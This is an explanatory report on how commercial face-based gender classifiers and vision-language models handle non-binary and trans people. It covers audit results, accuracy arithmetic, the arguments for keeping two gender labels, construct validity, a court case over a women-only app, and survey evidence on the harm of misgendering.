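As with the stock photographs, the gendered words often contradicted each other. Microsoft's software labelled a woman in a low-cut red dress "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". It gave a muscular trans man both "man" and "woman", although its gender classifier had correctly returned "male". As the woman in the red dress shows, the labels can conflict for anybody, so it would be a mistake to read such a mixture as a crude recognition of gender diversity. The researchers could not determine what in a photo had triggered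 the labels.

The services' labels also referred to femininity more than masculinity. They included "actress", "starlet" and "women's shorts", while the only comparable male labels the team found were IBM's "muscle man" and "male person".

Users often described their gender in captions using terms for which the classifiers had no label. People who used #man or #woman seldom wrote about gender, whereas users of the other hashtags described their experiences, declared their gender or criticised the idea that appearance reveals it. The researchers paraphrased or combined captions so that nobody could trace the users. One genderqueer user declared their post a "non-binary zone" and asked readers not to use "girl" or she/her, but all four classifiers returned "female". For an agender person wearing a T-shirt with the words "not cis" ("cis" is short for "cisgender", meaning not transgender), Amazon's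 classifier returned "female" and the other three returned "male".

In the T-shirt case the services disagreed and were all wrong, so a customer could not have found the right answer by comparing vendors. Reading the shirt might have helped, but a face classifier crops the shirt out or ignores the writing. A photograph can therefore contain good evidence of someone's gender identity outside the face.

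### How far the audit's numbers can be trusted

A hashtag is still only a proxy for identity, though it is a better guide than a stranger's guess. Many posts carried two or more of the seven hashtags, and a person who used both #transman and #nonbinary might be non-binary but scored as a man in the test. Scheuerman and colleagues also warn that people labelled #man or #woman are not necessarily cisgender, although CU Boulder described them as cisgender.

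The sample consists of people who chose to post photos of their faces tagged with a word for their gender. They may dress or pose differently from people who are more private. Robin, who lists pronouns in a profile but doesn't tag photos, would not be in it. The requirement for clear photos probably made the services look more accurate than they would be on ordinary uploads. The team did not analyse skin tone, so the audit can't show whether the failures reported in *Gender Shades* and those on trans people compound each other.

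The software tested is from 2019, so the measured figures, such as 70.5% for trans men, should not be quoted as the performance of current services. But the zero accuracy for non-binary people still applies to any product with only two labels, however much its other scores have improved.

### Has anyone repeated the test?

Nobody appears to have published a newer audit of commercial gender classifiers that includes non-binary people, or a comparable test of vision-language models on photographs of people who say they are non-binary. In 2025, Quaresmini and Zanotti still relied on the 2019 figures.

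The closest candidate is FHIBE, a collection of images that Sony AI built to test software for bias. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, all of whom consented to this use. They reported their own pronouns, which the researchers sorted into six categories. The researchers asked for pronouns because people tend to share them publicly, while questions about gender identity or sex can be more sensitive. Pronouns are an imperfect proxy for gender identity, since a non-binary person may use "he" or "she", but they come from the person in the picture.

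The team used the images to test CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. Given both gendered and neutral descriptions, CLIP picked a neutral one for 69% of people who use he/him but 38% of those who use she/her. It also often misgendered people whose hair did not fit the stereotype for their pronouns, such as long-haired people who use he/him. BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use she/her as for people who use he/him.

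The main paper reports these gender results only for he/him and she/her. The data include other pronouns, but the published results do not show how the models treated the people who use them. CLIP's neutral answers are not evidence that it recognised someone as non-binary, because it also gives them to most people who use "he".

Cost may be one reason such tests are rare. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues spent nearly $308,500 on collecting images and around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. Another team could now use the same images for the missing comparison, if enough people in them use pronouns other than "he" or "she".

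Other recent research comes near the question without answering it:

- Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, examined whether a model's answers change with the identity of the user who asks. Non-binary was one of the identities they gave the user, not the person in the picture.
- *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) includes a small trial with androgynous faces. Its authors stress that the trial concerns how a face looks, not how anyone identifies.
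- *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) found that every model it tested agreed with human annotators about gender more than 94% of the time, but the only genders on offer were male and female.
- Girrbach and colleagues checked the model they used for labelling pictures against 229 photographs and found that it matched the annotators' two-label judgements on 228.

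The last two results show that current models reproduce observers' perceptions of gender very well. A model could score 228 out of 229 on such a test and still be wrong about every non-binary person in it.

### Forced label, no answer, or exclusion

A two-label system can give a non-binary person one of its two labels or abstain (return no answer because its confidence is low), or the people who run it can leave non-binary people out of the data. Recall for non-binary people is zero in all three cases, because none of them produces the right answer. The cases differ in how many people the system misgenders, which an evaluator has to count separately.

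Suppose the classifier in the invented test abstains whenever its confidence falls below some cut-off. It abstains on 490 of the 9,800 men and women, which removes half of its 196 mistakes about them. It also abstains on 20 of the 200 non-binary people and labels the other 180 "male" or "female".

| Treatment of the 200 | Non-binary people misgendered | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forced label | 200 | 96.04% |
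| Abstention, with unanswered cases ignored | 180 | 97.07% |
| Abstention, with unanswered cases counted as errors | 180 | 92.12% |
| Forced label, but excluded from the test | 200, none of them visible in the test | 98.00% |

The test that leaves out non-binary people gives the highest figure, although the program would still misgender all 200 of them in use. The two rows for abstention differ by five points, even though the program behaves identically in both.

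*Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* ranks programs that guess gender from names, and the top program depends on whether an answer of "unknown" counts as an error. Gender API had the lowest error rate (7.9%) when unknown answers counted as errors, and gender-guesser had the lowest (2.6%) when they were ignored.

How much abstention helps non-binary people depends on how many of them get low confidence scores. The figure of 20 in the example is invented. Robin's "female, 0.99" would be above any sensible cut-off, and a low score can come from a badly lit photo as easily as from an androgynous face. The 2019 audit did not publish confidence scores for the non-binary photos, so we can't tell from it how common each case is.

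Abstention can also lead to exclusion at a later step. *Beyond Content* (2025), a study of how grammatical gender affects image generators, asked three vision-language models whether the people in generated pictures were male, female or neither. If no two models agreed, the picture counted as "neither". The researchers then calculated the male share as male / (male + female), which drops every "neither" from the total. With 50 pictures labelled male, 30 female and 20 neither, the result would be 62.5% male, and a reader would not see that 20 pictures had been left out. Girrbach and colleagues also removed 302,829 generated images, about 9% of their total, because their model could not clearly identify the gender of anyone in them.

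This does little harm when the people are invented, and it may be the best way to compare how women and men are portrayed. If a shop applied the same formula to its visitors, the percentages of men and women would add up to 100, and any non-binary visitors would be either left out of the total or counted as men or women.

Counting unanswered cases as errors keeps them in the accuracy figure but does not distinguish a wrong label from no label. A program that gave no answer for the 200 non-binary people and the same answers as before for everyone else would misgender none of the 200. Its accuracy would still be 96.04%, the same as that of the program that misgendered them all. To distinguish the two programs, an evaluator has to report results for non-binary people separately, including how many received a wrong label and how many received none.

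## The reasons given for keeping two categories

Many researchers who use two-label classifiers know that the output can't match a non-binary person's identity. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025), a study of co-authorship in computer science, relies on programs that guess gender from names but acknowledges that they "could not correctly label any non-binary faculty in our census".

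People give five main arguments for keeping two categories. Three of them, about rarity, missing data and protection, start from how few non-binary people there are. The other two concern what the label measures and what researchers can learn from it. Most defences in technical papers are only a few sentences long and leave some premises unstated.

### Rarity

The argument from rarity is about priorities:

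1. Non-binary people make up roughly 0.1% to 0.3% of adults in the Canadian, Scottish and American counts.
2. Errors about so few people barely change how often a classifier is right.
3. Developers have limited time and should spend it where it removes the most errors.

Therefore, they should improve the two labels they have before doing anything about non-binary people.

The population counts and the accuracy arithmetic in the earlier sections bear out the first two premises.

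The weak point is the assumption that a developer should count errors without asking who suffers them. Suppose a classifier is right about men and women 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent from one photo to the next. Over 50 photos, a man can expect one wrong label, which is a nuisance. Robin, the non-binary person with the they/she profile, gets a wrong label on all 50 if identity is the target.

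A defender of two categories can accept all this and still argue that a third label would add more errors than it removes. A program might recognise 80% of non-binary people and mistake only 2% of men and women for non-binary. In a population of one million with 3,000 non-binary people, it would correctly label 2,400 people as non-binary and wrongly give 19,940 men and women the same label. Nearly nine in ten of its "non-binary" labels would be wrong, and the new label would create up to 19,940 errors while removing 2,400.

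This is a serious objection to guessing that someone is non-binary, but a much weaker reason for guessing that they are a man or a woman, because a developer could ask people their gender instead or leave the field empty.

### Missing data

Rarity also makes it hard to collect examples, which leads to another argument:

1. A program can learn a label only from examples that carry it, and developers can test the label only on people whose gender they know.
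2. Hardly any databases include enough people who have said that they are non-binary.
3. Nobody should release a label that they cannot train or test.

Therefore, classifiers should keep two labels until better data exist.

Official statisticians face a version of this problem. According to Western Standard, a Canadian news site, Statistics Canada considered adding a non-binary category to its monthly unemployment reports but decided that the group was too small to produce reliable figures. By a rough calculation, a random sample of 100,000 Canadians aged 15 and over would include about 140 non-binary people. If 8% of them were out of work, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the monthly figure could fall anywhere from about 3.5% to 12.5% by chance.

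Some of the shortage, though, comes from the two labels, since a database that offers only two can't record anyone who fits neither. *Interact and React* (2025) examines contributors to React, a popular programming tool, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The author inferred gender partly from names, but also read users' short biographies of themselves, and identified 975 non-binary contributors. More people declared a non-binary gender in their biographies (566) than declared that they were women. The count includes only people who chose to mention it, and 975 programmers would not be enough to train a face classifier, but someone who looked only at names would have concluded that there were no non-binary contributors.

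Testing takes far less data than training. With photos from 300 non-binary volunteers, an evaluator could estimate the share that a program confidently labels "male" or "female" to within about six percentage points. A company that lacks training data may therefore be justified in not offering a third label, but it should still test how its two labels affect non-binary people. If nobody should release an output they haven't tested, that rule applies to existing products too.

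The best reply in defence of keeping two categories is that a database of non-binary people's faces would be dangerous.

### Protection

That worry is the basis of the only argument of the five that appeals to non-binary people's own interests:

1. Non-binary people face a higher risk of violence and discrimination, so a list of them could do great harm in the wrong hands.
2. A system whose only answers are "male" and "female" cannot produce such a list.
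3. For many non-binary people, staying off the list matters more than getting a correct label.

Therefore, two labels are safer than three.

Statistics Canada uses similar reasoning when it publishes data. Girard and Ménard (2025), in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information*, explain that the agency asks about gender in detail but publishes most of its figures in two categories, "Men+" and "Women+". They cite the small size of the non-binary population and its greater risk of violent victimisation. Staff distribute non-binary respondents between the two categories at random. In an invented region where 34.8% of the men and women are men, each non-binary person has a 34.8% chance of being placed in "Men+". Assigning people by sex at birth would make statistical sense, but the agency doesn't allow it because it considers random assignment more prudent and respectful.

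A third gender option on a form can expose people. In *Beyond the Boolean*, Bouma-Sims and Acar (2023) describe a company website that asked employees to choose "male", "female" or "diverse" and used the answer to set their default profile picture. One non-binary employee, who was not fully open about their gender at work, picked the option that suited them best. The site then gave them a silhouette that did not match how they presented to colleagues.

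Both cases support the premise about danger, but neither justifies a two-label classifier. Statistics Canada asks people for their gender, keeps the answers, and publishes three categories for the country as a whole. It hides detail only when it releases figures for smaller groups or areas. Because it allocates non-binary people at random, no one can tell from "Women+" how a particular non-binary person looks or what sex the hospital recorded. A face classifier, by contrast, labels an identifiable person based on appearance. For the employee's case, Bouma-Sims and Acar propose no longer linking profile pictures to gender.

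Two labels also protect people only if nobody can combine them with other information, such as the pronouns already on Robin's profile. If a border agency compared a face classifier's output with passports marked "X", every one of those passports would produce a mismatch.

The risk of exposing non-binary people is a much stronger argument against adding a third label than for keeping the other two. Someone could use a program that claims to detect non-binary people to scan a crowd, or old photos of people who have told nobody they are non-binary. But the labels "female" and "male" can also help someone single people out. A system that infers no gender protects non-binary people at least as well as one with two labels, and it also protects women.

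### What the label is supposed to measure

The most common defence in technical writing is that critics have mistaken the target:

1. A measure should be judged by how well it captures what its makers set out to measure.
2. The makers set out to estimate sex, or the gender that observers perceive, and make no claim about identity.
3. There are two sexes, and observers nearly always see a man or a woman.

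Therefore, two labels are the right number, and "female" is not an error about Robin.

*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) justifies using two categories on the grounds that it studies perception. The paper examines whether users of a programming help site treat men and women differently, and it infers gender from names and countries. It argues that what a typical user would assume about a stranger's gender "is likely to be binary". It acknowledges that this method excludes non-binary people but says that it suits a study of bias in perception. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) similarly asks readers to treat its labels as classifications of names, not as observations of anyone's identity.

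The philosopher Sally Haslanger's account of gender supports taking perceived gender seriously. She defines being a woman or a man as a social position that others assign according to a person's observed or imagined body. On this account, someone whom others treat as a woman is in a woman's position, however that person identifies. Katharine Jenkins objected that this wrongly counts some trans men as women, and proposed that gender has two senses, one for social position and one for identity.

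In *Much Ado About Nothing*, which recounts this debate, the trans philosophers Hernandez and Bell (2025) doubt that "gender identity" names anything substantial. They suggest that a person's gender identity is the gender they identify as, with no deeper inner fact behind it. Critics of classifiers therefore can't treat identity as a settled concept that developers overlooked. But these doubts don't support the classifiers either, because Hernandez and Bell want people to accept trans people's genders without demanding an explanation.

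#### The view that sex is the category that matters

Sullivan (2025), in *Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, argues in detail for sex as the default target. The British government commissioned the review, which covers data collection in public bodies and research. Sullivan describes sex as biological, determined at conception, and unchanging across time and place. The review recommends against the phrase "sex assigned at birth" on the grounds that a birth certificate only records an existing fact. Sullivan also holds that people with differences of sex development, or intersex conditions, "have a sex" and are not a third sex.

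Sullivan's default question is "What is your sex?", with the answers "Female" and "Male". Sullivan recommends that organisations ask a separate question if they also want data on transgender or gender-diverse people. Sullivan argues that combining the two makes it unclear what is being measured and disadvantages people with diverse gender identities, because nobody can then track how they fare as a distinct group. On this view, someone can record a non-binary person's sex as female or male without denying that the person is non-binary, because sex and gender identity are separate.

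Jay Todd and Felicity Callard argue that the Sullivan Review ignores the complexity of sex development and much research on how society shapes both sex and gender, according to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026). They add that some intersex people could not answer a two-option question accurately, and that a broader approach to sex can reduce the risk of harm in medical care.

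#### Construct validity

Even if sex is the right target, a program that analyzes faces may not measure it well. In social science, a construct is something that researchers can't observe directly, such as intelligence or social status, and have to infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it captures.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied this idea to computer systems. One of their examples is software that selects American patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. Even when its predictions were accurate, it passed over many Black patients, whose care had cost less than that of white patients with similar needs because they had poorer access to it.

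Jacobs and Wallach stress that construct validity is a matter of degree and divide it into seven aspects, three of which are especially useful here.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a measure covers the substance of the construct. When people disagree about what the construct is, as they do about gender, the measure's makers must at least state which meaning they have chosen. A vendor that returns a field called "gender" without defining it does not meet this requirement. According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, face classifiers are meant to predict the categories woman and man, but their output reasonably corresponds to female and male.

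A measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not pick up something else by mistake. Wearing a wig does not change a person's sex, but AWS warns its customers that it might change the software's output. If sex is the target, most of the labels that trans men received in the 2019 audit were wrong, so people who think sex is what matters have as much reason to distrust the software as its critics do.

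*Convergent validity* is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure gives "a false sense of security". The near-perfect agreement between current models and human annotators is therefore good evidence about perceived gender, but only indirect evidence about sex and none about identity. Even the evidence about perception is limited, because annotators who may answer only "male" or "female" can't report that they are unsure, which makes them look more certain than they are.

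Perceived gender is therefore the best-supported target. Sullivan's position fits asking people better than scanning their faces, although Todd and Callard say that Sullivan's review also encourages researchers to record sex from their own observation. They warn that this practice, which a face classifier would automate, could miscategorise both trans and cisgender people.

The College Fix offers a more practical defence. It argues that an inner condition may not be visible, so it is unclear how companies could build face software that did not rely on typical features of each sex. Quaresmini and Zanotti also hold that a face does not reveal gender, but they conclude that the person in the picture should be able to correct the result.

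### When a label addresses, sorts or admits someone

A developer's statement about what a classifier is meant to predict matters much less once another company uses the output to make decisions. If a shop's software reads "gender: female" and greets Robin as "Madam", the shop is using the label to decide how to address Robin, whatever the developer meant by the field. Sullivan's review recommends that organisations keep people's preferred names and titles separately from data on sex. So even someone who strongly defends the view that there are two sexes would not use a sex classifier to choose a person's title.

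Sorting people raises a different problem, because gender is usually a proxy for something else. *Much Ado About Gender* (2023) reviewed research on search and recommendation systems, and found that 62 papers used two categories while 11 used a third or acknowledged non-binary people. Twenty-one papers used gender data for personalisation. One of the 11 added "unisex" and mixed categories to predict which sizes online shoppers prefer. A customer's past orders would presumably predict size more directly than any gender label. Extra categories like these also don't necessarily recognise anyone's identity, and the review found that none of the 11 papers had categories that affirmed non-binary people.

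Using gender classification to decide whom to admit has the most serious consequences, and AWS recommends against using its predictions for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services. VGSO's *Full Federal Court hands down landmark decision on gender identity discrimination*, a government solicitor's account, reports that Giggle for Girls, an Australian app for women only, screened users by verifying their sex with facial recognition. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, uploaded a selfie in 2021. The software let her in, according to the judgment by Perry, Abraham and Kennett (2026), but a person later reviewed her access and restricted it.

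Tickle sued, and in May 2026 the Federal Court of Australia ruled on appeal that the app and its founder, Sally Grover, had excluded Tickle because of how she looked in the selfie. The court held that this was direct discrimination on the ground of gender identity and doubled her damages to 20,000 Australian dollars (*Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, 2026). The judges stressed that they were interpreting a statute, not ruling on whether it was desirable, and that nobody had argued that any of the statute's general exemptions applied.

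ADF International's *Australian court dismisses appeal to uphold biological reality* (2026) called the ruling a blow to "women-only spaces" and described Tickle as a man who identifies as a woman. People who share this view think the software made a mistake when it admitted Tickle, while those who regard Tickle as a woman think the mistake came later, when a person removed her. A more accurate classifier of appearance would not have settled the dispute, because neither side thinks that looking like a woman entitles someone to join. The case did not concern a non-binary person, but the same difficulty would arise if Robin applied. Someone would have to decide whether a women's app is open to them, which a score such as "female, 0.99" cannot determine.

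Jacobs and Wallach count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity. A gender label may therefore be valid enough for reporting averages but not for controlling who can go through a door.

### Usefulness for research on inequality

Averages are where two labels have their strongest defence:

1. Inequality between women and men is worth measuring.
2. Many large collections, such as databases of scientific papers, contain people's names but not their genders.
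3. Non-binary people are too few to alter a comparison between women and men.
4. A rough measure with known errors is better than no measure.

Therefore, researchers may sort people into two groups for this purpose.

*The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) defends name-based inference as "a practical approach" for describing overall patterns when people have not reported their own gender. The researchers also manually reviewed 238 authors at leading universities who had each written more than 100 papers and whose gender the software could not determine. Among comparable authors with known labels, 758 were men and 131 were women. The researchers concluded that the procedure does not materially distort the balance between men and women.

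The premise that non-binary people barely affect the comparison is well supported. If 0.3% of authors are non-binary and a program labels every one of them a woman, the measured share of women rises by only 0.3 percentage points. Other errors can be much larger. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) used Genderize.io, which performs poorly on Chinese and Korean first names, so it excluded authors with the 60 most common surnames from those countries. According to the StackOverflow study, some women choose male-sounding usernames to avoid bias, which makes women harder to count where bias is worst.

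The argument that a binary measure is better than none is less convincing when a finer measure is available. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* used name lists that return more detailed labels, but reduced those labels to men, women and unknown. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025) instead scores each first name by the probability that someone with that name is male. If 60% of people named Robin are men, the name scores 0.6, whereas a two-label program may label every Robin "male". The study then compares how often other papers cite authors with more masculine and more feminine names.

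However, the results then describe names, and only indirectly the people who have them. The scale also still runs from female to male, so a score near the middle does not mean "non-binary", just as it does not in a face classifier. A two-label study gives not even a rough estimate of how often non-binary scientists publish or how others treat them.

### Causes that critics infer

People give, or could give, these five arguments for using two categories, but a particular product may have two for other reasons.

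Critics tend to point to other causes. Thieme and colleagues blame shared databases and a research culture that prizes performance and accuracy, which leaves little room for people the labels do not fit. Others point to advertisers. Bouma-Sims and Acar cite earlier research finding that advertising systems often put users into two groups even on sites that offered more inclusive options. Developers almost never cite advertisers' wishes as a reason in technical papers, so this explanation rests on how the systems work and who pays for them.

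Bouma-Sims and Acar's evidence suggests that developers keep two categories out of habit. They interviewed 15 software developers and collected 917 discussions from programming forums on Reddit. Most of the interviewees were open to more inclusive forms, but the code posted on Reddit overwhelmingly offered only "male" and "female". The forums contained very little discussion of how to use gender data properly, and programmers rarely considered whether they needed it. The study included few interviews and concerned forms, not classifiers, but it suggests that many developers have never weighed the arguments for two categories.

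An argument for keeping two categories can be sound even if nobody had it in mind when they built the product. The arguments that binary labels are useful and that they refer to perceived gender together support using them to compare groups of women and men, provided the labels are clearly marked as perceived gender and the results have no consequences for any individual. A lack of data justifies waiting to add a third label, but it doesn't justify applying the existing two to everyone.

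The arguments from rarity and protection, if sound, would support the general use of two categories, since neither depends on what the label is for. But both are stronger as objections to guessing that someone is non-binary than as reasons to guess "male" or "female". The view that sex is what matters could also support general use, if sex were the relevant fact for every purpose and software could read it reliably from a face. Sullivan's separate record for names and titles is already an exception to the first condition, and a wig may be enough to make the software wrong about someone's sex.

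## What being misgendered by a machine does to people

A face-analysis service that labels a trans man "female" gets his gender identity wrong, but a better program might have labeled him "male". No program with only those two labels can correctly classify Robin, the non-binary person with the they/she profile.

Quaresmini and Zanotti distinguish two wrongs. Misgendering a trans man denies that he belongs to the gender he identifies with, whereas misgendering a non-binary person erases their gender and forces them into one of two others. In *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham, 2018), a genderqueer interviewee found it "annoying" that it doesn't occur to other people that "Non-binary is a thing".

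The difference affects what people can do about a wrong label. A trans man in the same study angled his jaw in photographs to look more masculine online, which might also lead a classifier to label him "male". Robin could not get the label "non-binary" by changing appearance, because a binary classifier doesn't have that label. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021) points out that forms with only two gender options similarly make non-binary users misgender themselves.

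A non-binary person may find one of the two wrong labels, "male" or "female", worse than the other. Jacobsen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Misgendering and the health and wellbeing of nonbinary people in Canada*, give the example of someone recorded as female at birth who takes testosterone or wears masculine clothes so that strangers will take them for a man. For that person, "male" is wrong but less distressing than "female". An evaluation that counts both labels as the same error would not measure this difference.

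Whether a label upsets someone is also separate from whether it is accurate. Even people who think only sex matters could accept that "female" distresses the trans man. Robin, who uses both "she" and "they", might not mind software that writes "she" but still object to being recorded as a woman.

### What 13 trans people expected

Hamidi and colleagues interviewed 13 trans people by phone, for about 85 minutes on average. Eight described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer, bigender or gender non-conforming. Three worked in technology. The researchers described how companies and authorities might use gender classifiers, for example in marketing, security and robots that talk to people, and asked participants to imagine a system getting their gender right or wrong.

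All 13 thought that misgendering by a machine could do harm. Seven expected it to be worse than misgendering by a person, three expected no difference and three expected it to be better.

For some of the seven, being misgendered by a machine would add to a burden they already had. A non-binary technologist called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts" and did not want a robot adding to it. The technologist was more tolerant of human mistakes because "people you can correct", and a trans woman made a similar point.

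Others were troubled by the apparent objectivity of computers. One trans man said that a person's perception is uncertain, but that a program's "more precise mathematical analysis of me" would make the mistake more hurtful. A non-binary participant knew that software carries its developers' biases but was not comforted by this, because the wrong label would then come from many people and an expensive product. Two participants also expected to start judging themselves by the machine's standards.

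The three who expected no difference thought machines were as subjective as people. One argued that a person would ultimately be responsible either way, because a person had designed the system.

Some participants expected being misgendered by a machine to be better than being misgendered by a person. One of them, a trans woman who worked in technology, said she would think, "Oh, this machine is stupid", and draw conclusions about its designers. Another participant thought a person's mistake could mean more, depending on who made it, while a robot's verdict would be "fake objective".

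Much of this disagreement depends on what people believe about computers. People who think a classifier measures a fact about them may take its label as a verdict and find it harder to dismiss than people who think it repeats its makers' assumptions. Explaining where the labels come from might therefore make a wrong one less hurtful, although the study didn't test this.

Hamidi and colleagues do not report the non-binary participants' answers separately, but their list of participants lets us count them. Of the eight, five expected misgendering by a machine to be worse than misgendering by a person, two expected no difference and one expected it to be better. Even if these eight people were a random sample, the true share who expect it to be worse could be anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. The division of all 13 participants into groups of seven, three and three also simplifies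 what they said, since one of those who expected a machine to be better also appears among those who thought its apparent objectivity made misgendering worse.

The greatest limitation, which the researchers acknowledge, is that no system labelled any of the participants during the study. The interviews explain why people might find a machine's mistake hurtful, but they don't measure how much it hurts. Later writers have sometimes given the result more weight than this. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) cites the interviews as research suggesting that "many individuals" perceive automatic misgendering as more harmful than misgendering by people.

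### Labels that people actually received

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues studied the gender labels that Twitter, now called X, had already assigned to its users. Twitter inferred gender from sources such as users' account information and the links they clicked. The label was several menus deep in the settings, behind a password. In May 2020 the researchers posted a survey on Twitter with instructions for finding the label, and 109 people responded over four days.

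Nineteen percent said the label was wrong. The share was 8% among straight men, 16% among straight women and 25% among gay men. These subgroups were small, and the researchers acknowledge that LGBTQIA+ people seem overrepresented in the sample, perhaps because the topic or the researchers' own networks attracted them.

The 19% includes some users who had told Twitter their gender, so it doesn't exactly measure how often Twitter's inference was wrong. Sixteen respondents remembered doing so, and 15 of them said the label was correct. Without those 16, the error rate rises to about 22%. But 61% of all respondents couldn't remember whether they had entered a gender, so users may have supplied some of the remaining labels too.

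Only two respondents were non-binary, and both had a wrong label, as expected from a system that recognised only male and female. One of them, however, said they had given Twitter their gender. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest that respondents may have misremembered what they entered, or that Twitter may have replaced a user's answer with its own inference. The survey can't show which happened from a single case.

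The survey had no question about how respondents felt about their labels, so it shows that a large company misgendered some of its users, but not whether this distressed them. Many respondents may not have known the label existed until they read the instructions.

Beretta, Voto and Rozera (2024), in *Decoding faces*, came closer to measuring a reaction. They built an online survey around a working face classifier that could label faces only as "man" or "woman". Participants submitted a picture of their face, saw the program's guess, reported whether it was right, and rated their discomfort from 1 to 10. They also rated their discomfort during any earlier experience of being misgendered, and said how far they agreed that misgendering by a machine is worse than, better than or no different from misgendering by a person.

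The program was trained on only 2,000 celebrity photographs. Its accuracy on other photos fluctuated, so it probably misgendered some men and women as well as the non-binary participants.

Just after seeing a classifier's guess about their own face, many participants strongly agreed that being misgendered by a machine is worse than being misgendered by a person, but almost as many responses indicated that it is better or no different. The earlier interviews were similarly split, seven to six.

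The results are hard to use beyond that. Beretta and colleagues call them preliminary, and the text does not give the number of participants or their average discomfort, or compare non-binary participants' discomfort with other people's. The paper reports in one place that people who made less effort to express their gender through their face felt more discomfort after misgendering, but suggests the opposite in another. Participants who agreed that misgendering by a machine is worse also tended to agree that it is better. The paper describes these answers as consistent, but it is more likely that some people misread the questions or that something went wrong in the analysis.

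Another weakness of the design is that the program did not misclassify participants at random. People whose gender a classifier gets wrong may well be misgendered by strangers too, so someone who felt very uncomfortable might have been reacting to the program, to years of similar mistakes by people, or to both. Beretta and colleagues also compared discomfort that participants remembered with discomfort they had just felt, and memory can make an old experience seem milder or more severe than it was.

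### What studies of misgendering by people show

There is much more evidence about misgendering in daily life. Jacobsen and colleagues used a 2019 survey that asked trans and non-binary people in Canada aged 14 and over how often "people" misgendered them by using the wrong names, pronouns or gendered language. The non-binary results come from 1,091 respondents.

| Respondents | Misgendered daily | Weekly or monthly | Yearly or less |
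|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people | 59% | 30% | 11% |
| Trans men and women | 25% | 43% | 31% |

Part of the gap probably exists because there is no recognised way to look non-binary. Among non-binary respondents, 44% said cisgender people never realised they were trans or non-binary without being told. Even among those who had received all the gender-related medical care they wanted, about 40% reported being misgendered daily.

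Rates of daily misgendering also varied widely by pronoun. Among people who had asked others to use new pronouns, 76% of those who used only they/them reported being misgendered daily, compared with 14% of those who used only he/him. So did 53% of those who used several pronouns or less common ones, a group that would include Robin.

Most non-binary respondents (58%) felt very or quite upset when someone misgendered them, while 25% felt neutral and 17% felt little or no upset. Only 13% corrected people most or all of the time. This complicates the argument that machines are worse because people can't correct them, since few respondents regularly correct other people either. They may still value being able to, and some may correct close friends but not strangers.

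The link with lasting mental health problems was weaker than these reactions might suggest. Jacobsen and colleagues scored anxiety from 0 to 20, and the average was 10.7. After adjusting for age, income, disability, social support and other factors, they found that people misgendered weekly or monthly scored 0.56 points lower than those misgendered daily, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. People misgendered yearly or less scored 0.73 points lower than the daily group, but there were few of them and the difference was not statistically significant. After the same adjustments, they found no significant association with depression or psychological well-being.

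The researchers had expected a stronger link and offer several explanations. Distress may be intense but fade too quickly to show up in a questionnaire about the past week or two. Depression scores were so high throughout the sample that there was little variation to explain. Support from other people may also protect against the effects. The adjustments could also have weakened the link. If misgendering makes people feel less at home in their communities, adjusting for their sense of belonging removes some of the harm the study was trying to measure.

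Jacobsen and colleagues surveyed participants only once, so even the association between misgendering and anxiety doesn't show which came first. Frequent misgendering could make people anxious, anxious people could notice or remember it more often, or hostile surroundings could cause both.

The same caution applies to a survey of 610 non-binary people in the United States and Canada. In *Associations Between Misgendering, Invalidation, Pride, Community Connectedness, and Trauma Among Nonbinary Adults*, Colson, Matsuno and colleagues (2024) found that people who reported more misgendering and invalidation (treatment of their gender as unreal) had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Pride and connection to a community did not significantly weaken the association. This result does not support the idea that community protects people, although the two surveys measured different symptoms.

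*Burned out by the binary* (2024) describes in more detail how misgendering might wear people down. In 29 interviews, non-binary employees said it was common and highly stressful. They said that anticipating it and deciding how to react added to the strain, even when nobody had misgendered them. The study links both kinds of stress to burnout. Interviews can show how people explain their exhaustion, but they can't measure how much of it misgendering causes.

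Reviews that combine binary and non-binary trans people can make the evidence look more specific than it is. *Beyond She and He*, a review of research on gender-neutral pronouns, reports that trans people associate misgendering with anxiety, guilt, hostility and less authentic social interactions. Hamidi and colleagues cite an American survey in which 41% of trans respondents had attempted suicide, compared with 56% of those who were regularly misgendered at work. People in the second group may also have faced harassment or lost jobs, so the survey can't show how much of the gap is due to misgendering. These figures also don't show how non-binary people fared.

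### From a person's mistake to a program's

These surveys and workplace interviews all concern misgendering by other people. How far their findings apply to machines depends partly on whether the person labelled notices. A greeting such as "Madam" on a shop's screen is much like the same word from a shop assistant. A wrong gender in Twitter's settings is unlikely to upset anyone who never looks there, although it may still affect what Twitter shows them.

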